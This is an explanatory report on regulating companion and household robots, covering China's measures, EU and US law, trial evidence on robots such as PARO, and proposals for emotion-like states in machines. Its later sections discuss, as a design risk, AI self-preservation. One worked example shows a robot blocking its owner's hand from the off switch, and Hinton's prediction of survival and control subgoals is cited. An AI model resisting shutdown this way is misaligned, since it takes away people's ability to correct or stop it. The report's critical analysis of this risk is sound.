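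A trial of only the combined robot would have produced the figure of 12 without explaining it. Testing the features only separately would have missed the extra five, so the combined robot would need to start again with a small number of users. Each household would have to test only one version, because an owner who has spent a month with a smiling robot may keep trusting it after the smile disappears.

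In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, similarly treat emotional manipulation and physical danger as different kinds of risk that need different rules. They argue that a body does not necessarily strengthen emotional influence, since a chatbot leaves more to the user's imagination, though they expect the risks to compound in robots that closely resemble a particular person. They base this on judgement rather than experiments, but if they are right, testing a chatbot could reveal much about dependence before anyone builds the robot.

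Most robots already on sale have only one of the two features, but there is no checkpoint that a product with both must pass before release.

### China's rules

China has the fullest official version of staged release, spread over several sets of rules. The most detailed are the interim measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures do not mention robots, but 段 and colleagues advise makers of companion robots that one product may fall under both these measures and the rules for physical machines.

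A provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator in any of these cases:

- It launches a human-like service or adds a related function.
- New technology changes the service significantly.
- The service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.
- A safety risk could affect national security or the public interest.

Regulators can also demand an assessment at other times. The assessment must cover, among other things, users' ages and how long they use the service, how the provider responds to users in extreme distress, what protects children and older people, and whether the provider has fixed earlier problems. A provider that discovers a serious safety risk must act, for example by limiting functions or suspending the service.

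These triggers resemble gates, but the provider assesses itself, and the measures do not require it to wait for the regulator's approval. The user thresholds also suit apps better than robots. No single robot maker is likely to have 100,000 monthly users soon, since the whole Chinese industry may build only about 100,000 humanoids in 2026. After its launch assessment, a company could expand from ten homes to tens of thousands without a second assessment, unless it changed the technology or a new risk appeared.

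The measures also direct officials to support a sandbox platform, a controlled setting where providers can test their services. The measures encourage but do not require companies to use it.

Other provisions bar providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human company a design goal. Providers must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. The service must also stop promptly when someone asks to leave, which would rule out a companion that urges a lonely person to stay and talk.

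The measures also bar providers from offering minors a virtual relative or partner. If the measures apply to robots, one of UBTECH's donated look-alikes that played a child's absent mother would appear to break this rule.

The fine for a violation that harms someone's life or health can reach 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), roughly a fifth of the price of the most expensive U1. Regulators can also shut down the service, which would be a greater threat to a large company.

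Ethics review comes before a project begins. Under trial measures that ten Chinese agencies issued in April 2026, companies that develop AI must set up ethics committees or use an outside review centre. An application includes the project plan, data sources, intended users, a risk assessment and an emergency plan, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which has an English translation. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It must review approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

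Certain projects then go to a panel of outside experts, with follow-up reviews at least every six months. These include systems that combine people and machines and have a significant effect on behaviour, emotions or health. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may well be among them. But companies may avoid the expert review if another approval or registration process already includes ethical requirements.

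This is the Chinese procedure closest to a gate, because reviewers can refuse a project. Its main weakness is that the first decision often belongs to a committee inside the company that wants to carry out the project. Reviewers also cannot tell from 30 days of reading a plan whether people will become dependent on the system, so the follow-ups every six months may matter more than the initial approval.

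On November 30, 2026, the Science Ministry issued ethical guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots. Global Times reports that developers of robots meant for emotional interaction or long-term companionship must assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty in disengaging. They must give users a way to end the relationship, and may not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that a robot's degree of autonomy should help determine its risk level and how closely people supervise it. A major update, new function or new setting calls for another risk assessment and, where necessary, another ethics review. These provisions come close to the rule for sending a system back, but they leave developers to work out how much attachment is too much.

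Two days later, on December 2, the Industry Ministry announced a proposal to develop a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) reports that the ministry is taking comments until December 9 on whether to start the project, and that no finished rule exists yet. The proposed standard would require a robot to keep identifying itself as a robot while it is on, and to have a one-touch switch that turns off its emotional mode. It would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship, forbid robots from inducing dependence, and require the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact.

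The switch could also let researchers compare the same robot with its emotional mode on and off. But ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the standard will take 18 months to develop, which would end in mid-2028. At the rate officials expect for 2026, Chinese factories would build another 150,000 humanoids by then, though many would not go to homes.

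### Phased research on machines that might be conscious

Staged release could also protect machines, if some turn out to be conscious. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, propose that organisations move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious or to have richer experiences. At each step, organisations would study what they had built, assess how likely it was to be conscious, and consult outside experts before going further. They would add only the abilities a system needs, run few copies and restrict public access. An organisation that believed it had accidentally created a conscious system should generally pause and not deploy it.

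Staged release is meant to stop technology from "outrunning our understanding". Butlin and Lappas worry about what AI safety researchers call an overhang, in which an existing system has hidden abilities that a small change could unlock. A large jump in design might therefore produce far more experience than the builders realised. Smaller steps reduce that danger but do not remove it.

Butlin and Lappas reject Metzinger's ban on research into artificial consciousness. They accept that such research could help careless developers build machines that suffer, but developers could also learn from it how to avoid doing so. A ban on deliberate attempts would not prevent accidents. They cite Perceiver, an AI design whose creators unintentionally included parts of a global workspace, the shared store of information that is the basis of consciousness according to one leading theory. They also oppose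 training chatbots to insist that they cannot be conscious, because experts disagree about whether AI consciousness is possible. Suleyman recommends something close to such training.

Butlin and Lappas's proposal is hardest to apply when deciding whether a system can move to the next stage. A laboratory can measure whether a robot stops within ten centimetres, but there is no comparable test for consciousness, only qualitative judgements of how likely it is. As a rough rule, they suggest that deploying systems on a large scale is very unlikely to be justified if those systems are likely to be conscious. Under this rule, a robot that experts judged likely to be conscious would stay in the laboratory, however safe it was for people.

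### Competition between companies

Critics can object that companies under competitive pressure will not keep to the gates. A company that spends a year testing in 200 homes may lose its customers to a rival that sells to everyone at once. The company may then shorten the next stage, or define failure so narrowly that its robot always passes. Butlin and Lappas acknowledge a similar danger in their own field, where a company could ignore signs of consciousness that would delay a product. They recommend public commitments, directors responsible for enforcing them, and independent auditors who work for several competing companies, so that no auditor depends on a single client. They concede that strong incentives may still defeat these measures, and they expect laws to be necessary.

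A law requiring every seller to pass safety tests before release removes much of the advantage of skipping them, at least within one country. It also gives companies an opportunity to press for easier tests. According to ABC Color, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft China's proposed ethics standard. They know the machines better than most officials do, but they also have an interest in tests that their current products can pass. Publishing the test results, including the failures, would make weak tests easier to spot.

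Staged release also costs companies less while they cannot build robots fast enough to meet demand. UBTECH, for example, has far more orders for the U1 than it expects to fill in 2026, so a gate that limited the first year to 2,000 homes would have cost it few sales, if any. The same limit will be much more expensive once factories can fill every order, so governments would find it easier to introduce gates now. Companies may also be more willing to accept staged release than a ban, because they can still sell some robots during testing.

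### Early users and consent

A second objection is that staged release turns the first customers into test subjects. Supporters can reply that people who buy an insufficiently tested robot are already test subjects, but without an operator, a stopping rule or anyone collecting the results. This is a good reply to those who favour immediate sale, but it does not answer those who want to hold the robots back, because nobody would face the risk under a ban. Staged release therefore needs consent that volunteers can give freely and withdraw easily.

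*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) recommends planning consent, compensation and ethics review before anyone meets the robot. Volunteers would need to know which tests the robot had failed, what nobody had tested, what it records, who can watch, who pays for an injury, and what happens when the trial ends. Attachment is a risk even if the robot works perfectly, because a volunteer who has grown fond of it may have to give it back.

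Someone who has paid $20,000 for a household robot may put up with near misses that would make someone testing it for free quit, so companies should lend robots to early users or guarantee a full refund. China's November guidelines give research participants the right to withdraw their consent, but that right does little to protect users of a companion robot that pleads with them when they say goodbye.

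Visitors have not agreed to take part in a trial. *Fostering Robots* (2025), a proposed framework for robots in homes, recommends notices for visitors, a way to opt out of recording, and a log of complaints. These measures address privacy better than physical danger, since a notice by the door does not protect a two-year-old. During a trial, the robot could return to its dock when a visitor arrives and stay there until every adult agrees, or for the whole visit if small children are present. Cleaners and paid carers are in a harder position because they might lose their jobs if they refuse to work near the robot. Their employer would have to offer them other work or have the robot switched off during their shifts.

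For people with dementia, a signature at the start of a trial is not enough. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that consent in care is rarely a one-time event, because residents' abilities change, staff rotate and relatives come and go. Families may also want more monitoring than the resident does, so a relative's permission should not be enough on its own. Someone with legal authority could approve the trial, and carers could check the resident's reaction each day and treat distress, or even turning away, as a refusal.

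The safeguards in China's proposed standard would help these residents less than other users. A person with dementia may hear the robot identify itself and forget a minute later, or agree to physical contact without understanding the question. In a shared lounge, one resident also cannot agree on behalf of everyone else.

If strict consent rules limit trials to healthy adults who understand the risks, the people most likely to become dependent on a robot or to miss its mistakes will first encounter it after it goes on sale. Makers could run a separate, closely supervised stage for each vulnerable group once the robot has passed with other volunteers, and sell to that group only after it has passed there too.

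## The case for product-safety law and learning from use

Staged release can mean the longest wait for the people who would benefit most, since makers would try robots on healthy volunteers before offering them to frail or lonely older people. Supporters of a third approach would let companies sell robots much as they sell cars and kettles. Makers follow technical standards, outside laboratories certify some of the more dangerous products, and a company whose product injures someone pays compensation. If a fault appears after sale, regulators can order a recall. Engineers revise the standards as they learn from use, so nobody has to list every failure mode in advance.

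### Why existing law might be enough

Factory robots are the best example. Most used to work behind fences. When companies began selling lighter arms that work beside people, engineers wrote a separate technical specification for them. Companies could use the new arms while experts refined the rules, and in 2025 engineers moved the specification's contents into the main standard for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition limits the force and pressure of a collision and relaxes some requirements for robots too weak to pose much hazard.

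Liability also gives makers a reason to look for failures that no regulator has thought of. Suppose one robot in 200 will cause an injury for which its maker must pay $20,000, and a $40 sensor on each robot would prevent these injuries. The expected compensation is $100 per robot, so the maker saves money by fitting the sensor, even if no rule requires one.

Special barriers for robots could also favour large companies, because the cost of a test programme barely depends on how many robots a company sells. If a programme cost $3 million, it would add $30 to the price of each robot for a company that sold 100,000, but $6,000 for one that sold 500. European lawmakers have partly accepted this point. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that the EU's amended AI Act will give companies with up to 750 employees less paperwork and easier access to test environments.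 In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real".

Finally, delay matters more for older users. An 82-year-old who waits three years for a companion robot may lose much of the time in which it could have helped. How much they would lose depends on how well these robots work.

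### What companion robots have achieved

The largest trial of PARO, the robotic seal, involved 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same sessions with a PARO whose robotic features had been disabled, making it a plush toy. The third group received only its usual care.

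On video, residents with the working PARO showed slightly more pleasure (0.20 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small) and slightly less agitation (0.12) than residents who received usual care. Staff questionnaires showed no difference in agitation. Residents looked at the working robot much more than at the plush toy (0.61) and talked somewhat more with it (0.29), but their mood and agitation were not significantly better. PARO's movements and cries therefore held people's attention, but much of the comfort may have come from having something soft to hold. The PARO group also showed a little more anger than the usual-care group in weeks one and five, though with so many comparisons this could be chance.

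A smaller trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, tested PARO in group homes without help from health professionals. It compared one session a week with three among 85 people with dementia. More frequent sessions reduced the burden on caregivers, but the improvement in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. Reducing the burden on caregivers is still a benefit, even if residents change little.

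Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, combined results from 34 randomised trials of many social robots, with 2,476 participants including both older people and children. Of seven outcomes, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and apathy in dementia, improved significantly, by 0.44 standard deviations. That result came from six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. Kim and Jeon concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use. Earlier reviews were more favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* lists one that covered 14 studies of people with dementia and found a significant reduction in agitation.

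Loneliness is closer to what UBTECH and its competitors promise to relieve. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports one of the better trials of a talking robot for this purpose. The researchers recruited 73 lonely people who lived alone in or near Tokyo and gave a random half of them a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The 3.1-point difference was statistically significant, but less than half the seven points the researchers had assumed would be meaningful when they planned the trial.

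However, trained human operators wrote the robot's replies at any hour, and the robot read them aloud. The control group received no comparable attention. The trial shows that kind messages from a person, delivered by a robot, can ease loneliness for a month, but it provides little evidence about AI.

The evidence on robots that talk without human operators is weaker. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, reviewed 17 studies of robots, chatbots and voice assistants for older people without dementia. In before-and-after comparisons, loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation, but some people might have improved anyway. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised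 trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect on loneliness, but its margin of error included both a large benefit and a large harm.

Studies of Hyodol, a South Korean talking doll with the manner of a loving grandchild, show how hard such results are to interpret. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 users for about six months. The number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51, and average loneliness fell by 2.7 points on the scale used in Tokyo. But the study had no control group, and the users also received home care and remote mental-health interviews. The 14 users whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not improve significantly. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, another study of Hyodol, found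 a benefit at three months that had disappeared by six.

Companies make much stronger claims. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* states that its tabletop companion, ElliQ, reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. The company sent the survey to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it. If none of the 105 who didn't complete it had benefited, the figure would be about 60%. Elizabeth Broadbent, a researcher discussing the survey with The Robot Report, said the next step should be a randomised trial.

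These machines could do very little physically. PARO weighs about as much as a newborn baby, has no hands and does not speak. Hyodol is a doll, and ElliQ swivels and nods but has no face or limbs. None of them could pick up and drop a pan of boiling water. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that Figure 03, a humanoid that its maker began testing in homes in late 2025, has jointed hands with sensors that detect a force of three grams. Current language models can also hold an open-ended conversation on almost any subject, while most of the talking systems in these studies conversed only within narrow limits.

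The trials are therefore a good reason to keep PARO on sale, but they provide little evidence about the benefits or dangers of a humanoid that can cook and converse. Such a robot might help far more than a mechanical seal, since it could bring someone a glass of water as well as keep them company. But until someone measures that help, supporters of rapid sale cannot say how much of it people would miss because of a delay.

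### What the technical standards check

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards for robots. They are usually voluntary, but in Europe, following a standard that the EU has formally recognised helps a maker show that its product meets the law.

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is the standard that comes closest to covering a household humanoid. Its three main types of robot are mobile servants, machines that physically assist a person, and machines that carry people. The standard addresses batteries, sharp edges, collisions, navigation errors, people who fail to notice the robot, and hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, which would include the glass on the sloping table. But it has less than a page on incorrect decisions, compared with about eight pages on hazards from motion.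 It also leaves more complete numerical data on children, older people and pregnant women to future editions. The British standards organisation BSI notes that ISO 13482 does not cover robotic toys or ethical issues, so it offers little help with emotional dependence.

A replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in the final approval phase in June 2026. It extends to commercial as well as personal service robots and adds information on the reliability of safety functions. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition and Ingold mentions a 2025 update, but both references were premature.

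ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and is much more specific. It requires, for example, an emergency stop and a reduced-speed function that limits movement to 250 millimetres a second. Unitree's companion dog can move eight times as fast. The standard also sets different collision limits for trapping a hand against a surface and pushing an arm away. The EU formally recognised the new edition on September 7, 2026, according to IBF Solutions. But the standard does not apply to household products or to service robots that the public can approach (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025).

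ISO is also drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need power to stay upright, as most humanoids do. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which suggests publication in mid-2028. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, and it will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* refers makers to other standards such as ISO 13482, whose current edition has about a page on stability control.

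### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, turns many of these concerns into legal requirements. Perlo and colleagues explain that it covers materials, emergency stops and the risk of someone being trapped inside a machine. It also addresses machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, and forbids them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The maker of a general-purpose home robot would therefore have to define the task as a long list of chores and the space as the whole home, or restrict what the robot can do. The regulation also excludes some household appliances that fall under other EU rules, which could lead to disputes about whether a home humanoid is a machine or an appliance.

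The revised Product Liability Directive covers liability after an accident. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, and a defect can arise from an update or from what a machine learns after sale. If technical complexity makes a defect extremely difficult to prove, a court may presume one.

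The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so someone whose companion robot contributed to diagnosed depression could sue. The claimant would still have to link the illness to a defect in the robot, which could be hard because many lonely people become depressed without owning one. Someone who stopped seeing friends but had no diagnosis would probably have no claim.

The AI Act regulates emotional technology more directly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the current dates, which lawmakers changed in July. Bans on manipulative techniques and on emotion recognition in workplaces and education have applied since February 2, 2025. Violating them carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2, 2026, providers have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

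Neither ban would keep the U1 out of European homes. The manipulation ban applies only when a system seriously distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A robot that pleads with its owner to stay up and talk might meet that test after months of lost sleep, but would be unlikely to after one night. The emotion-recognition ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes and does not cover private homes. In a care home, it might be legal for a robot to estimate how residents feel but illegal for it to estimate how nurses feel.

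Outside workplaces and schools, the Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use of biometric data. The requirements for such uses start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices follow on August 2, 2028. For machinery, the European Commission must now transfer the relevant AI requirements into machinery law in time for August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that makers could otherwise have faced two overlapping sets of obligations.

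The later dates give companies a reason to sell early, because the high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). According to Legal 500, authorities will judge changes by type and model, so a company that starts selling a robot in 2027 may be able to keep selling the same model under the old rules. It is unclear how many updates to the robot's AI would amount to a significant change.

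### American law

The United States has no mandatory federal standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. Ingold, a specialist in AI governance, explains that the Consumer Product Safety Commission designed its system for products that change little after they leave the factory. Other agencies handle privacy or workplace injuries, but none has overall authority. A lawsuit after an injury might involve the company that built the body, the developer of the AI model, the firm that combined them and the owner who gave a vague instruction.

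Several states regulate chatbot conversations instead. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

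SB 243 does not mention robots, but it probably covers some of them. Its definition of a companion chatbot resembles the one in California's later ban on chatbot toys, and it excludes only some voice-controlled speakers, which implies that a physical device can count. The law would therefore probably cover the U1 if UBTECH sold it there. It would not cover PARO, which cannot talk, or a dishwasher-loading robot that only took orders. Even for the U1, SB 243 would regulate only the conversation, not how hard the robot could grip someone's arm.

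### Risks that the rules miss

Perlo and colleagues compared American, British and EU rules with four kinds of risk from embodied AI:

- Physical risks include accidents and deliberate attacks, such as a hacker who persuades a robot to ignore its safety limits.
- Informational risks include false statements and the loss of privacy to a machine that carries cameras from room to room.
- Economic risks include lost jobs and the concentration of wealth among those who own robots.
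- Social risks include discrimination, unclear responsibility for accidents, and unhealthy attachment.

In 2025, they found that existing rules at least partly covered physical risks from ordinary robots, self-driving cars and software agents, but that rules on attachment were significantly lacking in all three categories. California's chatbot law and China's new measures have since narrowed this gap, but neither sets a test for a robot that combines touch, movement and displays of affection.

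The physical rules work best where a machine's surroundings are clearly defined. Cars, for example, usually stay on roads, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company legally responsible while a car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues point out that home-care and teaching robots have no similar legal tradition to build on. American plans for overseeing self-driving cars could extend to other robots, but it is unclear which agency would take charge. Laboratories that test locks and materials may also lack the skills to judge a robot that makes its own decisions.

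The rules that apply after sale also have problems. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months. The regulation also requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times, but does not make clear whether this means stopping an action or sending a software update, or who should do it. Investigators need these details settled before an accident, because they cannot use deleted records to find the cause.

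Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory safety evaluations and certification before public use. Each robot would come with a document describing its training, test results, safety measures and intended settings, and governments could ban its use outside those settings. A toy would face different tests from a self-driving limousine. They also want robots to carry recorders that preserve sensor data and, where possible, the system's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. The recorders would create a privacy risk, since a thief could steal footage from inside the home.

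The proposal argues that liability and voluntary standards are not enough. It also warns against relying heavily on liability, because unpredictable court decisions could discourage useful products. Clear tests before sale could therefore help companies as well as customers.

Attachment causes another problem for learning from use, which depends on owners reporting faults and returning dangerous products. Jung and colleagues describe users of the Hyodol doll who knit clothes for it and cover it with blankets. Someone who treats a robot as a grandchild may forgive near misses that would lead them to return a kettle, and may ignore a recall. If the most attached owners report the fewest faults, a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that a companion robot is safe.

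### Extending the existing rules

Supporters of product-safety law can reply that these gaps call for amending familiar rules. Perlo and colleagues largely agree. They urge governments to fill gaps in existing frameworks rather than start again after a disaster.

Ingold suggests how the United States could do this. Requirements would rise with a robot's physical abilities and autonomy, from fixed smart speakers to humanoids in care settings. A company that followed approved safety rules would be liable only if it was negligent, while one that ignored them would have to pay for any harm its product caused. The negligence standard would reward compliance, but it could leave some victims uncompensated when a robot fails despite its maker's care.

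For software updates, Ingold borrows from American medical device regulation, which lets a manufacturer get advance approval for defined categories of change and then make those changes without a new application each time. A robot maker might have permission to improve how its robot recognises cups, for example, but need a new review before making it stronger or more affectionate. This would suit companies that update their robots every week, if testers could check whether a change to one ability had altered another.

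He accepts that checks before sale add costs and could disadvantage American companies against foreign competitors that face fewer rules. But he points to drones, where early federal rules allowed a commercial industry to grow. Lower requirements for weak robots, or shared public test facilities, could reduce the burden on small companies without exempting the most dangerous products.

Physical safety is easier to add to existing law than emotional safety. Engineers already measure the force of a collision, and they can gather better data on how much a child's hand can withstand. A regulator could require an off switch for emotional displays, as China proposes, but it has no enforceable limit on emotional attachment comparable to a limit on collision force.

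## The case that emotion-like states would make robots safer

Supporters of the fourth approach argue that a robot with no equivalent of fear or concern would be more dangerous than one that had them. A person without empathy can know how much an action will hurt someone and do it anyway, and a robot that recognises pain and responds with a kind phrase may have the same defect. The argument is about functional emotions, the internal states that change a system's behaviour, rather than outward expression. A regulator can require a switch that turns off a robot's smile, but the switch may not change how the robot decides what to do.

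### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose giving intelligent machines a goal of their own, which is to keep themselves in working order. Living things do this through homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as body temperature within limits that allow survival. Man and Damasio argue that in creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help guide behaviour. They expect machines built on the same principle, using the flexible materials of soft robotics, to have an equivalent of feeling and to cope better with a range of surroundings.

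In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university, Crable explains how this might work in software. The system would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea.

Battery charge and motor temperature are obvious variables for a household robot to regulate, but it could keep both within limits while the person beside it bled, because neither depends on that person's condition. The safety argument therefore depends on designers linking the robot's condition to that of the people around it.

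Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, argue in *Science Robotics* that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on predicting what people feel and performing a suitable response. They believe this approach promotes sociopathic behaviour and that only an AI that is itself vulnerable can have full empathy. Damasio told Crable that such a system must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

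Jonas Kaplan, another member of the group, argues on practical grounds that developers cannot write a rule for every decision a flexible system makes, because a system that can do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harmful ones. Prompting a system to be kind may not be enough either. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student who works with Kaplan, found that a little prompting made chatbots adopt antisocial personalities, while strongly prosocial prompts left them only neutral.

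The comparison with sociopaths has limits. A human sociopath usually wants something, such as money or status, while a machine such as a kettle lacks empathy but has no goals. The comparison is more worrying for an AI agent that pursues a goal over many steps and could treat people as obstacles. Concern for others also doesn't prevent accidents that a robot fails to foresee. A robot that cared about its owner would still drag a glass pitcher off the table while moving a lamp if it had not noticed the lamp's cord around the pitcher's handle.

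In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated agents in three simple worlds, where each agent tried to regulate its own internal state. Some agents could observe their partner's state. For others, the partner's distress also worsened their own condition. Agents helped each other only when their partner's distress affected them in this second way.

The agents could also learn to infer a partner's state from outward signs by working backwards from how they produce their own. This requires their bodies to be somewhat alike. A robot whose distress signal means an overheated motor cannot use that experience to infer that a person is having a stroke. It would have to learn human signs some other way, and it might then respond to the sign instead of the problem causing it. A robot that did badly whenever its owner looked sad might help her, but it might also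 leave the room or pester her until she smiled.

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for AI with "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton believes people will not be able to dominate AI that is more intelligent than they are. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. According to *Entrepreneur*, he did not know how to build such an instinct but considered it vital to try.

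He was still promoting the idea in 2026, when he explained that people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). That is a drawback in a household robot. Mothers also overrule their children for their own good, and a robot that cared in this way might refuse to let an 85-year-old go out in the snow.

### A reason to resist being switched off

The main objection to self-protecting machines is that they would have a reason to stop people from switching them off. Hinton himself, quoted in Futurism, predicts that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. A system can't finish a task after someone has turned it off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to keep running. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in a 2008 paper that Man and Damasio cite. Man and Damasio would make survival a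 goal in its own right, whereas for most machines it would be only a means to another goal.

Empathy would not necessarily stop a robot from resisting shutdown. Suppose a robot gains one point for every hour it is in good condition and loses 50 for every hour its owner is upset. It expects to run for another 10,000 hours. After seeing it mishandle a knife, its owner decides to get rid of the robot and reaches for the off switch. If the robot blocks her hand and she is upset for two hours, it loses 100 points. If she switches it off, it misses out on 10,000. The robot therefore blocks her, even though it gives an hour of her distress 50 times the weight of an hour of its own good condition.

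A designer could try to make the robot indifferent to shutdown by removing any penalty for being off. But the robot would still have to care about a low battery, and an empty battery also turns it off. A more modest design might protect the robot only against specific damage, such as overheating, without giving it a general aim to survive. That would avoid much of the danger but also lose much of what Man and Damasio wanted, because the robot would have less of a stake in its own future.

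Crable also argues that threatening an AI with total shutdown for misconduct could encourage it to avoid detection, and that someone may have to turn off a large robot by hand, perhaps too late. The same reasoning counts against a built-in wish to survive, because a threat of shutdown matters only to a system that would rather keep running.

Li and colleagues also report a worry that a system with negative states might regulate itself before doing its task. For example, a care robot might return to its dock to cool its motors while someone lay on the floor. Designers could partly address this by setting the robot's priorities. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated agent that must meet three competing needs to stay "alive". It keeps the needs separate, because avoiding flames does not help a creature that is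 running out of air, and prioritizes the most pressing one given the opportunities around it. A robot's designers could add its owner's safety to its needs, but they would have to make sure it came first. Solms and colleagues also argue that a system of this kind could feel, so it might be capable of the suffering that Metzinger wants to prevent.

Some researchers doubt that developers can avoid the issue by building machines without emotion-like states. Li and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that an autonomous agent must predict how good or bad an outcome will be, and that such predictions already serve the same function as emotions. If he is right, developers can choose only which emotion-like states a robot has and how strong they become.

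### How to find an emotion inside a model

Self-regulating machines still exist mainly as proposals, simulations and early prototypes. But language models, which plan the actions of many current robots, have acquired something like functional emotions without anyone designing them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), which reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that models pick up these states from human writing, because predicting what an angry customer will write next requires some grasp of anger. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant, and the model may draw on the same knowledge when its developers' instructions do not cover a situation.

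As a model processes text, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. The researchers listed 171 words for emotion concepts, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

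In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the calculation for a version of this method. They average the activations for one emotion and subtract the average across all the emotions. They then remove the main patterns found in neutral material and scale the result to a standard length.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If stories about fear produce average activations of (6, 2), and the average across all emotions is (4, 3), then the difference, (2, −1), is the direction of fear. Researchers measure fear in a new passage by checking how far its activations lie in that direction.

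Steering uses the same vector to change what the model does. While the model is running, researchers add some amount of the vector to its activations, so that (5, 3) might become (7, 2), without changing the prompt or the model's training. They can also subtract the vector to weaken the state. If the model's behaviour changes, this is evidence that the pattern affects behaviour and isn't only correlated with it.

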